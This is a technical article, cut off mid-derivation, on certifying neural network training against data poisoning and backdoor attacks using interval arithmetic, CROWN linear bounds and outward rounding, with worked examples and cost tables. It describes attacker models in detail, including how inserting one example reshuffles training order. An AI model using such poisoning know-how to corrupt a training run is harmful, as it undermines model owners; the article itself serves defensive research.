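# Interval and Symbolic Bounds on a Gradient Descent Step with Poisoned Training Data

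## What a training step on poisoned data must enclose

A data poisoning attack alters some of a machine learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want it to fail in general or on particular inputs. A backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger, a pattern that causes errors only when it appears in an input. Most defences target known attacks, and Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe the result in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* as an arms race in which even the latest defences offer no guarantees.

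Certification means proving a limit on what any attacker could achieve within stated rules. For a model trained by gradient descent, the proof can bound the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Altering the training data can change their final values. Even one real-valued feature can be altered in infinitely many ways, so nobody can retrain on every version of the data. But it is possible to compute a region that provably contains the final parameter values from every version, and the practical way to do so is to follow training one step at a time.

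Three groups published versions of this idea in 2024, all rooted in abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) runs gradient descent on all possible versions of a dataset at once, for linear models and data with missing or faulty entries but no attacker. Sosnin and colleagues studied neural networks under poisoning and called their method Abstract Gradient Training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) added data deletion and exact optimization encodings. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) covers poisoning together with changes to the test input. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) replaces the interval arithmetic of *FullCert* with an optimization problem for each step.

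### The step as a chain of operations

Let f(x, θ) be a model that maps an input x to an output, where θ stands for all the parameters together. The training data D consist of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and a label. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from initial parameters θ₀ and repeats one update, each time on a small part of the data, the batch Bₜ:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · (1/|Bₜ|) · Σ ∇L(f(xᵢ, θₜ₋₁), yᵢ)

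The sum runs over the examples in the batch. L is the loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the label. Its gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The learning rate α sets the length of the step. In practice a computer works through this formula as a chain of simpler operations, and a proof can take them in the same order:

1. **Forward pass.** The input goes through the network layer by layer. Layer k multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, aₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ. It then applies an activation function, here the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: zₖ = ReLU(aₖ). The chain begins with z₀ = x, and the last layer's a, without a ReLU, is the output.
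2. **Loss gradient.** This is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For the squared error, (output − label)², it equals 2(output − label).
3. **Backpropagation.** The chain rule of calculus carries that derivative back through the layers. Each layer multiplies it by the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and by the weights. Multiplying by the layer's own input along the way gives the gradient for that layer's weights. The result is the per-example gradient gᵢ, the gradient of the loss on one training example with respect to all the parameters.
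4. **Clipping (optional).** Every coordinate of gᵢ that lies outside the range from −κ to κ moves to the nearer end of that range. The number κ is the clipping level.
5. **Averaging.** The mean of the per-example gradients over the batch is the descent direction Δₜ.
6. **Update.** The new parameters are θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − αΔₜ.

Sosnin and colleagues derive their bounds for plain SGD, but they note that the framework also applies to first-order methods with momentum or adaptive step sizes, such as Adam.

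### What the attacker may do

For a proof, an attacker is simply a set T(D) of datasets that could take the place of D. Two such sets matter most.

A bounded adversary may change up to n examples, each by a limited amount. If x′ᵢ and y′ᵢ are the altered input and label, then

‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε and ‖y′ᵢ − yᵢ‖ ≤ ν

must hold for each altered example, and all other examples stay as they were. The bars denote a norm, a measure of size. Under the maximum norm, the natural choice for interval methods, ε limits the change in each feature separately. For labels that name a class, a norm that counts changed entries lets the attacker flip a label outright. The attacker in *FullCert* is a special case with n equal to N: every training input may move by up to ε. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz and colleagues allow any rule that linear, bilinear, logical or whole-number constraints can express. One such rule leaves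 a particular class untouched; another allows a feature to increase but never to decrease.

A substitution adversary may replace up to n examples with arbitrary ones. Sosnin and colleagues call this kind of attack "unbounded". Clipping is necessary here because an arbitrary example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. Without clipping, a single poisoned example could move the parameters any distance in one step, and no finite region would contain the result. With clipping, its contribution to each coordinate of the sum is at most κ in size. The guarantee then applies only to a model trained with the same clipping.

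In both cases the attacker knows the architecture, the initial parameters, the training data and the order in which the data is used. Few real attackers know that much, but the analysis assumes it because a guarantee against the best-informed attacker also covers attackers who know less.

### Reachable parameters and sound bounds

Write M(D) for the parameters at which training on D arrives. These are the nominal parameters; "nominal" describes anything computed on the data as given, with no attack assumed. The reachable parameter set collects every value that training could arrive at under some allowed change to the data:

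R = { M(D′) : D′ in T(D) }

Nobody can compute R exactly except for the simplest models, because R depends on the whole history of gradients and perturbations. Lorenz and colleagues cite a proof that computing tight bounds on the final model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which most theorists believe is harder than NP. All the methods therefore compute a larger set S that contains R. A bound is sound if it contains every value that can occur, even if it also contains others. The over-approximation is the part of S that no allowed attack can reach.

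Erring on the large side is safe. Suppose the attacker wants to make some quantity J(θ) as large as possible, for instance the error on a test set. The worst parameters that the attacker can bring about lie in R, and so also in S. Hence

max of J over R ≤ max of J over S,

and the right-hand side is a valid limit on the damage. If every model in S classifies a test input correctly, no allowed attack can change that prediction. Counting the test inputs for which this argument succeeds gives the certified accuracy, a proven lower limit on test accuracy for every model in the reachable set.

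A failed certificate leaves open whether a successful attack exists, because a misclassifying model in S may belong to the over-approximation, where no attack can produce it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a region that covers all of parameter space is sound but cannot certify anything. The methods differ in how much over-approximation they add and how much computation they need to avoid it.

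The proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but the software rounds. In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation uses PyTorch, which does not support sound floating-point arithmetic, so small numerical errors could in principle let a reachable value fall outside a computed bound. They expect the effect to be negligible in practice, which seems reasonable for a certificate with some margin but less so for one whose margin is as small as the rounding error.

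### Two sources of uncertainty in one step

An attacker can influence the result of step t in two ways. Some examples in the current batch may be poisoned, which changes their gradients directly. Earlier batches may also have contained poisoned examples, so the step could start from any parameters θₜ₋₁ that those examples could have produced.

Inherited uncertainty affects more gradients than direct uncertainty does. A bounded adversary alters at most n examples, but every per-example gradient depends on θₜ₋₁, including the gradients of unaltered examples. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute two ranges for each per-example gradient. The first holds the example fixed and lets the parameters take any value reachable so far, and the second lets the example vary as well. The first training step has no inherited uncertainty, since θ₀ is a single known point, but every later step does.

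Certifying training against poisoned data differs from the older problem of certifying a finished model against altered test inputs, where the weights are fixed and only the input varies. During training both vary, and the network multiplies them together. The attacker can also act on many examples at once, and training takes many forward and backward passes, while a prediction takes only one forward pass.

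If Sₜ₋₁ is a sound bound on the parameters before the step, the bound after it must satisfy

Sₜ ⊇ { θ − αΔ(θ, B′) : θ in Sₜ₋₁, B′ in T(Bₜ) },

where Δ(θ, B′) is the descent direction computed at θ on the altered batch B′. The condition on θ accounts for all past poisoning and the condition on B′ for the present batch.

### Abstract domains

A computer cannot store an arbitrary set of infinitely many points, so each method uses an abstract domain, a family of shapes that a finite list of numbers can describe. The simplest is the interval, or box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each number but does not record how the numbers vary together. Polytopes, which are regions with flat faces, can record such relations, and so can zonotopes, a symmetrical kind of polytope. A richer family of shapes can fit the reachable set more closely but requires more computation per step.

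Zhu and colleagues give the definition in its general form. An abstract domain comes with two functions. Abstraction turns a set of points into a shape from the family, and concretization turns a shape back into the set of points that it describes. The one requirement is that a set which goes through both comes back with all its original points; it may come back with extra ones. Operations need a counterpart that works on shapes. For an operation g, this counterpart G, known as an abstract transformer, must satisfy

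g(u) lies in G(U) for every u in U.

For the ReLU and the input interval [−1, 2], the interval [0, 2] meets the condition and contains no extra points. The interval [0, 5] also meets it but is looser than necessary.

Abstract transformers compose. If G₁ encloses g₁ and G₂ encloses g₂, then applying G₁ and then G₂ encloses g₁ followed by g₂, because every output of g₁ is in the set passed to G₂. A method may even change domains along the chain, provided that each new shape contains the old one. For example, Sosnin and colleagues' method can bound the forward pass with linear functions and then use intervals for backpropagation.

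### Why one step is enough

Composition within a step extends to a whole training run by induction. Let S₀ contain only θ₀, and let each later Sₜ be the result of applying the abstract transformers for the step's operations in sequence, starting from Sₜ₋₁. Then Sₜ contains every parameter value that training can reach after t steps.

The claim holds for t = 0 because training starts at θ₀ whatever the attacker does. Now suppose it holds for t − 1, and take any allowed dataset D′. After t − 1 steps on D′, the parameters θ′ₜ₋₁ lie in Sₜ₋₁ by assumption, and the next batch is one that the attacker may produce. The forward pass on these parameters and this batch therefore gives an output inside the computed output set. The loss gradient at that output lies inside the computed set of loss gradients, and the same reasoning applies to backpropagation, clipping, averaging and the update, so θ′ₜ lies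 in Sₜ. Since D′ was arbitrary, the claim holds for t, and by induction for every number of steps.

Sosnin and colleagues prove this for intervals, but their reasoning does not depend on the shape of the sets. *MIBP-Cert* uses the same recursion with an exact solver at each step. A tighter bound on any single operation can therefore replace the existing one without a new proof for the other operations.

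The recursion can lose precision even if every step is exact, because it pairs any parameter value in Sₜ₋₁ with any allowed version of the current batch. Training usually makes several passes over the data, called epochs, and an attacker who alters an example alters it for all of them. The recursion also allows the example to be altered one way in the first epoch and another way in the second, which no single poisoned dataset can produce. This loss disappears with one pass over the data and a separate allowance of n examples for each batch, because the changes made to earlier batches then don't restrict the changes allowed in the current one.

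In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz and colleagues observe that they could in theory encode the entire training run as one optimization problem, which would carry the full description of each step into the next. They judge this computationally infeasible, so after each update they keep only a lower and an upper bound on each parameter.

### What has to stay fixed

Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attack does not change the initial parameters, the order of the data or the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps). Their certificates are valid only under these three assumptions, each of which supports a particular part of the induction.

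Training starts from a fixed initialization. Networks normally begin from random numbers, so a certificate applies only to training from one particular draw. Formally, S₀ could be a box of initial values, but a box wide enough to cover typical random draws would probably make the bounds useless even without poisoning.

The fixed order ensures that step t uses the batch for which the bound was valid. If other examples arrive at that step, their average gradient may lie outside the computed range. *How Iteration Composition Influences Convergence and Stability in Deep Learning* reports that the order in which gradient updates are composed also affects stability and convergence in ordinary training. An attacker can change the order without access to the training code by inserting one extra example, because the same random seed shuffles a list of N + 1 items differently from a list of N. Replacing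 an example in place leaves the order unchanged. Sosnin and colleagues mention that one can drop the fixed-order assumption by taking the smallest and largest values over the entire dataset at every step instead of over the batch. This covers any order but requires more computation and gives looser bounds.

Fixing the hyperparameters in advance prevents poisoned data from changing the learning rate or the number of training steps. Many training pipelines lower the learning rate when the loss stops falling, or end training when accuracy on held-out data peaks. Poisoned data can trigger either rule earlier or later than clean data would. The attacked run then takes steps of a different size, or a different number of steps, which the induction does not cover.

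If the attacker cannot see the order of the training data and the poisoned examples are spread uniformly over the batches, a statistical argument can bound how many land in any one batch. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantees are less conservative but hold only with some probability.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

A network with two parameters shows every operation in the chain:

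f(x) = v · ReLU(w · x)

The loss is the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. The batch holds four copies of the example x = 1 with label y = 1. Earlier steps, possibly poisoned, have left w in [0.9, 1.1] and v in [0.4, 0.6], with nominal values w = 1 and v = 0.5. A bounded adversary can change the feature x of a poisoned copy by up to ε = 0.1 but cannot change the labels, so ν = 0.

In the nominal step, the hidden value is ReLU(1 · 1) = 1 and the output is 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The loss gradient is 2(0.5 − 1) = −1. Backpropagation multiplies it by the hidden value to get the gradient for v, which is −1 · 1 = −1. For w it multiplies by v, by the slope of the ReLU and by x, which gives −1 · 0.5 · 1 · 1 = −0.5. All four copies agree, so averaging changes nothing, and there is no clipping. The update gives

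v = 0.5 − 0.1 · (−1) = 0.6 and w = 1 − 0.1 · (−0.5) = 1.05.

The output on x = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.63, closer to the label. A sound bound on this step must contain the point w = 1.05, v = 0.6 and every other point that the allowed starting values and altered features can produce.

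## Bounding the forward pass when inputs and weights are both uncertain

The forward pass of a poisoned step starts from two boxes, one for the parameters and one for the training input. Its bound consists of an interval for each hidden value and each output, which contains that quantity for every choice of parameters and input from the boxes.

For a bounded adversary under the maximum norm, the input box runs from x − ε to x + ε in each feature. Sosnin and colleagues use the same box for other norms because it contains every allowed input, but it also contains many that are not allowed. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole alteration, the corners of the box around a 784-pixel image are √784 ε = 28ε from x. For an example that the attacker leaves alone, the input box shrinks to a single point, but the parameter box stays the same size.

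### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each operation on numbers with an operation on lower and upper limits. The rules for addition and subtraction are

[l₁, u₁] + [l₂, u₂] = [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂]

[l₁, u₁] − [l₂, u₂] = [l₁ − u₂, u₁ − l₂].

Multiplication has to allow for signs. If one factor stays fixed, the product is a linear function of the other factor, and a linear function on an interval takes its extreme values at the ends. The smallest and largest products are therefore among the four products of end points:

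[l₁, u₁] · [l₂, u₂] = [min P, max P], where P = {l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂, u₁u₂}.

For [−1, 2] · [3, 4], the four products of the limits are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. When neither interval contains negative numbers, multiplying the two lower limits gives the new lower limit, and multiplying the two upper limits gives the new upper limit. For example, [0.9, 1.1] · [0.9, 1.1] = [0.81, 1.21].

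These results are exact when the two operands vary independently. If the operands share a variable, the result is still sound but may be too wide, which is called the dependency problem.

A matrix product consists of sums of products, so the same rules apply to matrices whose entries are intervals. The entry in row i and column j of AB is the sum of AᵢₖBₖⱼ over k. No entry of A or B occurs twice in this sum, so interval arithmetic finds the exact range of each entry of AB. However, it treats the entries of AB as unrelated, even though all the entries in one row depend on the same row of A.

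Each layer of the network then computes aₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ, where every entry of the matrix and vectors is an interval, and applies the activation function. Repeating this from input to output is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

Activation functions are easy to bound if they are monotone, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. The range of such a function σ over [l, u] is exactly [σ(l), σ(u)]. The ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are monotone, but some newer activations are not. For example, the SiLU, which is z times the sigmoid of z, is about −0.14 at z = −3 and 0 at z = 0, but dips to about −0.28 in between. A sound rule for such functions must check the turning points as well as the endpoints.

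### What changes when the weights vary

Ordinary robustness certification, where only the test input varies, is already NP-complete for a single forward pass, according to a proof cited by Lorenz and colleagues. But every layer multiplies its uncertain input by known weights, whose signs determine which end of each input interval gives the largest sum. A fixed matrix also maps a polytope, a region with flat faces, to another polytope, so polytopes pass through the linear part of a layer without loss of precision.

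Neither advantage remains when the weights vary too. Write a weight as w + δ and an input as x + η, where δ and η are the unknown deviations. The product changes by

(w + δ)(x + η) − wx = wη + δx + δη.

With fixed weights, the only error term is wη, which comes from the input perturbation η. Weight uncertainty δ adds the term δx, which affects clean examples too and adds up over a neuron's inputs. For example, if a neuron has 50 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight is uncertain by 0.01, the weighted sum is uncertain by 0.5 even if the attacker has not changed the current example.

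The term δη is the product of two unknowns. The points (w, x, wx) form a saddle-shaped surface, which a polytope can enclose but not match exactly because its faces are flat. This is one reason Lorenz and colleagues chose intervals for *FullCert*, since intervals are easier to multiply than general polytopes.

### Midpoints and radii

The rule with four end-point products is exact but slow for large matrices. It takes a minimum and a maximum for every pair of entries before summing, so it cannot use the optimized routines for ordinary matrix multiplication.

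Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, avoids the problem by storing each interval as a midpoint and a radius. Let A and B be interval matrices with midpoints M_A and M_B and radii R_A and R_B. The midpoint and radius of the product are

M = M_A M_B

R = (|M_A| + R_A) R_B + R_A |M_B|.

The bars denote the absolute value of each entry. The radius is the sum of the largest possible magnitudes of the three deviation terms above, as if all three could reach their maximum with the same sign. Every multiplication in the formula is an ordinary matrix product, so standard linear algebra libraries (BLAS) can compute it. A message on an IEEE mailing list, *Re: MidRad to/from InfSup*, reports a resulting speedup of orders of magnitude in INTLAB, an interval toolbox.

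This faster formula gives somewhat looser bounds. For [0.9, 1.1] · [0.9, 1.1], both midpoints are 1 and both radii are 0.1. The formula gives midpoint 1 and radius 1.1 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.21, so the interval is [0.79, 1.21] instead of the exact [0.81, 1.21]. The true product can be up to 0.21 above 1 but only 0.19 below it, and an interval centred on the product of the midpoints must extend by the larger deviation on both sides.

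Rump proved that the radius is at most 1.5 times that of the tightest interval, for the four basic operations and for vector and matrix operations. The product [0, 2] · [0, 2] reaches this factor. Its exact range is [0, 4], with radius 2, but the formula gives [−2, 4], with radius 3. The excess is small when the uncertainty is small relative to the midpoints. If both factors are positive and uncertain by a share ρ of their midpoints, the computed radius is 1 + ρ/2 times the exact radius, which makes it 5% too large in the example with 0.9 and 1.1.

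The limit of 1.5 applies to one product, but a network multiplies many times. Multiplying by a third interval [0, 2] gives [−6, 8], which is 1.75 times as wide as the exact range [0, 8]. Intervals that begin at zero are common in ReLU networks because a neuron's output has this form whenever the attacker could switch it off. The overestimation is worst only when the weights are just as uncertain, though, and bounds on such a network would be too wide to certify much anyway.

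Rump's algorithm needs four matrix products. Three appear in the formula, and the fourth is needed because a rigorous program computes M_A M_B twice, once rounding down and once rounding up. Nguyen (2012), in *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication*, describes an alternative that reduces the worst-case factor to 1.18 but needs nine products. This is 2.25 times the work, and the gain is negligible when the intervals are narrow. Lorenz and colleagues use Rump's algorithm. Sosnin and colleagues mention both and state that interval operations take at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones, which matches Rump's algorithm.

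### The forward pass of the small network

The network f(x) = v · ReLU(w · x) from the previous section has w in [0.9, 1.1] and v in [0.4, 0.6], and the attacker can move the feature x from 1 to anywhere in [0.9, 1.1]. The exact rules give

w · x in [0.9, 1.1] · [0.9, 1.1] = [0.81, 1.21].

The ReLU changes nothing because the whole interval is positive, so the hidden value also lies in [0.81, 1.21]. The output lies in

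[0.4, 0.6] · [0.81, 1.21] = [0.324, 0.726].

The nominal output is 0.5. The output reaches its lower limit when w = 0.9, v = 0.4 and x = 0.9, and its upper limit when all three are at their maximum. There is no over-approximation so far, because each variable occurs only once in the forward pass. Rump's formula would give an output interval of [0.274, 0.726].

The same calculation shows how much each kind of uncertainty contributes.

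| What can vary | Hidden value | Output | Width of output interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the feature x | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.45, 0.55] | 0.10 |
| Only the parameters | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.36, 0.66] | 0.30 |
| Both | [0.81, 1.21] | [0.324, 0.726] | 0.402 |

Ordinary robustness certification solves the problem in the first row. The second row applies to an unpoisoned copy of the example, and the third to a poisoned copy. Uncertain parameters alone make the output interval three times as wide as an uncertain feature alone does.

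### Where plain intervals lose precision

The small network has one neuron per layer. With more neurons, IBP loses the fact that they all read the same input. Consider

g(x) = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x),

with w₁ and w₂ both in [0.99, 1.01] and x in [0.9, 1.1]. Each hidden value lies in [0.891, 1.111]. IBP subtracts the two intervals and gets [−0.22, 0.22]. But both neurons are active, so g(x) = (w₁ − w₂)x. The bracket lies in [−0.02, 0.02] and g(x) in [−0.022, 0.022], a range ten times narrower. The interval calculation allows x to be 1.1 for one neuron and 0.9 for the other.

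In a deep network, this loss repeats at every layer. Suppose each layer has 50 neurons and the weights come from a common random initialization with a standard deviation of √(2/50) = 0.2. The absolute values of a neuron's 50 incoming weights add up to about 8. If half of the neurons in the previous layer are inactive, interval radii grow about fourfold per layer, even with fixed weights. By contrast, a small change in a random direction stays about the same size from layer to layer. Sosnin and colleagues note that interval bounds, and to some extent linear bounds, tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

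### Linear relaxations and CROWN

Keeping track of x itself, as in the calculation for g, avoids much of this loss. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 for trained networks, does this by bounding the output with linear functions of the input.

The obstacle is the ReLU, which is not linear. CROWN encloses it between two lines that are valid over the range [l, u] of its input a. There are three cases:

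- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and both lines are a itself.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive, and both lines are 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), so its equation is u(a − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αa for any slope α between 0 and 1. A common choice is α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 otherwise, which leaves the smallest area between the two lines.

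A linear relaxation bounds the ReLU between two lines. For an input a in the range [−1, 2], the upper line is 2(a + 1)/3 and the lower line is a. At a = 0, the upper line is 2/3, while the ReLU is 0.

CROWN then works from the output back to the input. To find an upper bound on one output, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden values, plus a bias. The coefficients are the weights of the last layer.
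2. Replace each hidden value with one of its two lines. A positive coefficient calls for the upper line, because a larger hidden value raises the output. A negative coefficient calls for the lower line.
3. The result is a linear function of that layer's a. Substitute a = Wz + b to turn it into a linear function of the hidden values one layer earlier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input x remains, then take the largest value over the input box.

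A lower bound uses the opposite lines. In matrix form, let Λₖ hold the coefficients of aₖ in the upper bound. The recursion starts with the identity matrix at the last layer and continues with

Λₖ₋₁ = (Λₖ Wₖ) ∘ λₖ₋₁,

where λₖ₋₁ lists the slopes of the chosen lines and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. At the input there is no activation function, so all the slopes are 1. If each line has the form slope · (a + offset), and Δₖ lists the offsets for layer k, the upper bound is

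Λ₀x + Σ Λₖ(bₖ + Δₖ),

with the sum running over the layers. The offset in the last layer is zero.

Backward substitution combines all the paths from an input to the output before inserting any range for x. In the example, CROWN first adds the coefficients w₁ and −w₂, then multiplies the sum by x, which gives [−0.022, 0.022].

### CROWN with interval weights

During poisoned training, the weights in this recursion are intervals, so Sosnin and colleagues extend CROWN by replacing each of its products and sums with the interval version. Each Λₖ becomes an interval matrix that contains the true coefficients for every allowed choice of weights. The upper limit of the final interval expression is an upper bound on the output for all inputs and parameters in their boxes.

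Step 2 depends on the sign of each coefficient. The method can still use the upper line if a coefficient's interval contains no negative numbers, and the lower line if it contains no positive numbers. But an interval such as [−0.1, 0.2] contains both, so some allowed weights require the upper line and others the lower one. The method then replaces that neuron's linear bounds with a constant bound, which no longer depends on the input.

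The final sum must include the constant. A sound way to do this is to multiply the coefficient's interval by the hidden value's interval, [σ(l), σ(u)], and add the result. For the coefficient [−0.1, 0.2] and a neuron whose input lies in [−1, 2], the hidden value lies in [0, 2] and the contribution in [−0.2, 0.4]. The recursion in Sosnin and colleagues' paper has a slip at this point. It sets the slope to zero and stores the constant as an offset, but then multiplies the offset by the coefficient that has just become zero. Taken literally, the formula gives a contribution of 0 where the true one could be 0.4. Adding the constant term separately fixes this without changing the rest of the construction.

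The ReLU also allows a less drastic fallback than a constant bound, one that still depends on the input. A ReLU output z is never negative, so if its coefficient c is at most 0.2, then cz ≤ 0.2z. Because 0.2 is positive, we can replace z with its upper line, 2(a + 1)/3, so the neuron contributes at most 0.2 · 2(a + 1)/3.

The fallback becomes more common as training progresses, because the parameter intervals widen at every step. Suppose the output weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If each weight can vary by ±0.01, about 8% of the weight intervals contain zero; at ±0.1, about 68% do. The method then uses constants for most of the last hidden layer and loses most of its advantage over plain intervals.

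### When plain intervals are tighter

Even without this fallback, CROWN with interval weights can be looser than IBP because it multiplies in a different order. For two linear layers, IBP computes W₂(W₁x), starting at the input, while CROWN computes (W₂W₁)x, starting at the output. The two products are equal for ordinary matrices but can differ for interval matrices, because each order discards a different dependency.

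A single hidden neuron is enough to show it. Let the hidden value be ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 known exactly, and let the output weight v lie in [0.5, 1.5]. IBP finds the hidden value 1 and the output [0.5, 1.5], which is exact. CROWN first computes a coefficient for each input: [0.5, 1.5] for x₁ and [−1.5, −0.5] for x₂. It then adds

[0.5, 1.5] · 2 + [−1.5, −0.5] · 1 = [−0.5, 2.5],

an interval three times as wide. Both coefficients contain the same weight v, but the sum allows v to be 1.5 in one and 0.5 in the other. IBP therefore forgets that neurons share their inputs, and CROWN forgets that the coefficients of different inputs share their weights. With fixed weights CROWN has nothing to forget, so this loss is peculiar to training.

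The relaxation of the ReLU can also make CROWN looser, whether or not the weights are fixed. On the range [−1, 2], the lower line a falls to −1, while an interval bound gives the ReLU's correct lower limit of 0.

To see which effect prevails, Sosnin and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the UCI household electricity data, a regression dataset with about two million records and 11 features. They ran their method with both IBP and CROWN in the forward pass and measured the average width of the parameter intervals at the end of training. The networks of varying depth had 64 neurons per layer, and those of varying width had one hidden layer.

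CROWN gave narrower parameter intervals for deeper networks, but IBP could be tighter for shallow, wide ones. This is consistent with how each method loses precision. IBP does not track inputs shared between neurons, and a deeper network has more layers where this loosens the bounds. With only one hidden layer, CROWN has little to gain and still loses precision from shared weights. The comparison covers only small networks and one dataset. It also measures the forward pass only indirectly, since the parameter widths reflect all the computations in each step over a whole training run.

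The two methods can be combined. Both intervals contain every value that can occur, so their intersection does too. In all their other experiments, Sosnin and colleagues compute both intervals and keep the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit for each number. This can also improve CROWN's bounds, because its lines depend on the range [l, u] of every earlier neuron, and a narrower range gives lines that lie closer together.

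### Cost

In an ordinary forward pass through a network with m layers of n neurons each, every layer multiplies an n × n matrix by a vector, which takes about n² multiplications per example. (Here n is the number of neurons, not the number of altered examples.) A batch of b examples therefore takes O(bmn²) multiplications, where O means "up to a constant factor". IBP takes about four times as much computation, which is the same order.

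CROWN takes O(bm²n³) time per batch. It must bound all n neurons of a layer before it can draw their lines, so it carries n rows of coefficients back at once. Each layer on the way then requires multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications. CROWN repeats the backward substitution for each of the m layers, which requires about m²/2 such matrix products in total. The factor b remains because each example has its own ranges and therefore its own lines.

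The ratio of the two costs is mn, apart from constants. For three layers of 100 neurons CROWN takes about 300 times as many operations. Graphics processors carry out many of these in parallel, so the difference in running time is smaller. Sosnin and colleagues report these times per training step:

| Task | With bounds (seconds) | Ordinary training (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
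| Handwritten digits | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| Steering angles | 53 | 42 | 1.3 |

They describe the overhead as typically less than a factor of two. It is below that on two of the four tasks, slightly above it on the electricity data, and almost a factor of ten on the retinal scans. Each test either used a small model or let the attacker affect only the last few layers. Computation that grows with n³ would add much more overhead for a wide network trained from scratch.

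### Rounding

A computer normally rounds each result to the nearest number it can store, so a computed lower limit can end up slightly above the true one. This can happen before the first calculation. The double-precision number nearest to 0.9 is about 0.90000000000000002, so a program that stores 0.9 as a lower limit excludes 0.9 itself.

The remedy is outward rounding: round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Standard floating-point arithmetic provides both directions. The midpoint-radius form needs the same care, even when a program only converts an interval [l, u] into it. One safe method is to round everything upwards and compute

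c = l + (u − l)/2 and then r = c − l.

The computed r is at least the true c − l, so c − r is at most l. The computed c is at least the true midpoint, so c + r is at least 2c − l, which is at least u. The converted interval therefore contains the original one.

Switching between rounding directions for individual operations is slow. Rump's *Fast Interval Matrix Multiplication* presents methods that need almost no switching, partly by estimating the rounding error of a whole matrix product in advance. A program can then multiply in the ordinary way and widen the result by the estimate. For a sum of n products in single precision, added in any order, the error is at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. Some other fast algorithms are rigorous only if the additions happen in an assumed order, and parallel hardware may use a different one.

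The published certification programs do not appear to take these precautions. Sosnin and colleagues and *FullCert* both use PyTorch, and neither paper discusses rounding. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication has no setting for outward rounding. Unless a program adds its own safety margin, the intervals it computes are not strictly sound, even though the method is sound in theory.

Whether the gap matters depends on its size relative to the attack. In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues allow changes of ε = 10⁻⁴ to images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. The worst-case relative rounding error for a sum over all the pixels is about 784 · 2⁻²⁴, or 4.7 · 10⁻⁵. For pixel values near 1, that is almost half the effect the attacker can have on the same sum. In practice rounding errors mostly cancel, and the typical error in the sum would be closer to 2 · 10⁻⁶. This supports Lorenz and colleagues'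 view that the effect is negligible in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

Outward rounding would guarantee only that the intervals contain the parameters training would reach in exact arithmetic, but the real model is trained with rounding. For a strict guarantee about that model, the intervals must also be widened by the rounding error of training. CROWN with interval coefficients is well suited to this, because a program that already carries an interval for every weight could absorb the error by making each interval slightly wider. Sosnin and colleagues point out that researchers had already studied linear bounds with interval parameters to make certificates sound in floating point.

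## Bounding the loss gradient and backpropagation

The backward pass begins with the loss gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. A poisoned label first affects the computation here, because the forward pass does not use labels.

### Squared error

For the squared error, the loss gradient is 2(ŷ − y), where ŷ is the output and y the label. If the output lies in [l, u] and the attacker can shift the label by up to ν, interval subtraction gives

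[2(l − y − ν), 2(u − y + ν)].

This range is exact for the given output interval because the output and the label vary independently and each appears once in the expression. Its width is twice that of the output interval, plus 4ν.

According to Sosnin and colleagues, poisoned labels do less harm in regression than poisoned features of the same strength, because a feature affects both the forward and backward passes, while a label affects only the backward pass. The small network with one weight per layer is too simple to show this difference. The interval for the gradient of v is 1.196 wide if the attacker shifts the label by 0.1, and 1.192 wide if the attacker shifts the feature by the same amount. The greater harm from features must therefore come from network size, since a larger network has many features that can all move by ε and more layers in which their effect can grow.

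### Cross-entropy

A classifier usually has one output per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits s₁, …, sₘ into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of class c is

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(sⱼ) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − s_c)),

where the first sum runs over all classes and the second over all classes except c. The cross-entropy loss is −log p for the labelled class. Its derivative with respect to s_c is p_c − y_c, where y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

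The probability p_c rises with its own logit and falls with every other logit. It is therefore smallest when s_c is at its lower limit l_c and every other logit is at its upper limit uⱼ, and largest in the opposite case:

1 / (1 + Σ exp(uⱼ − l_c)) ≤ p_c ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(lⱼ − u_c)),

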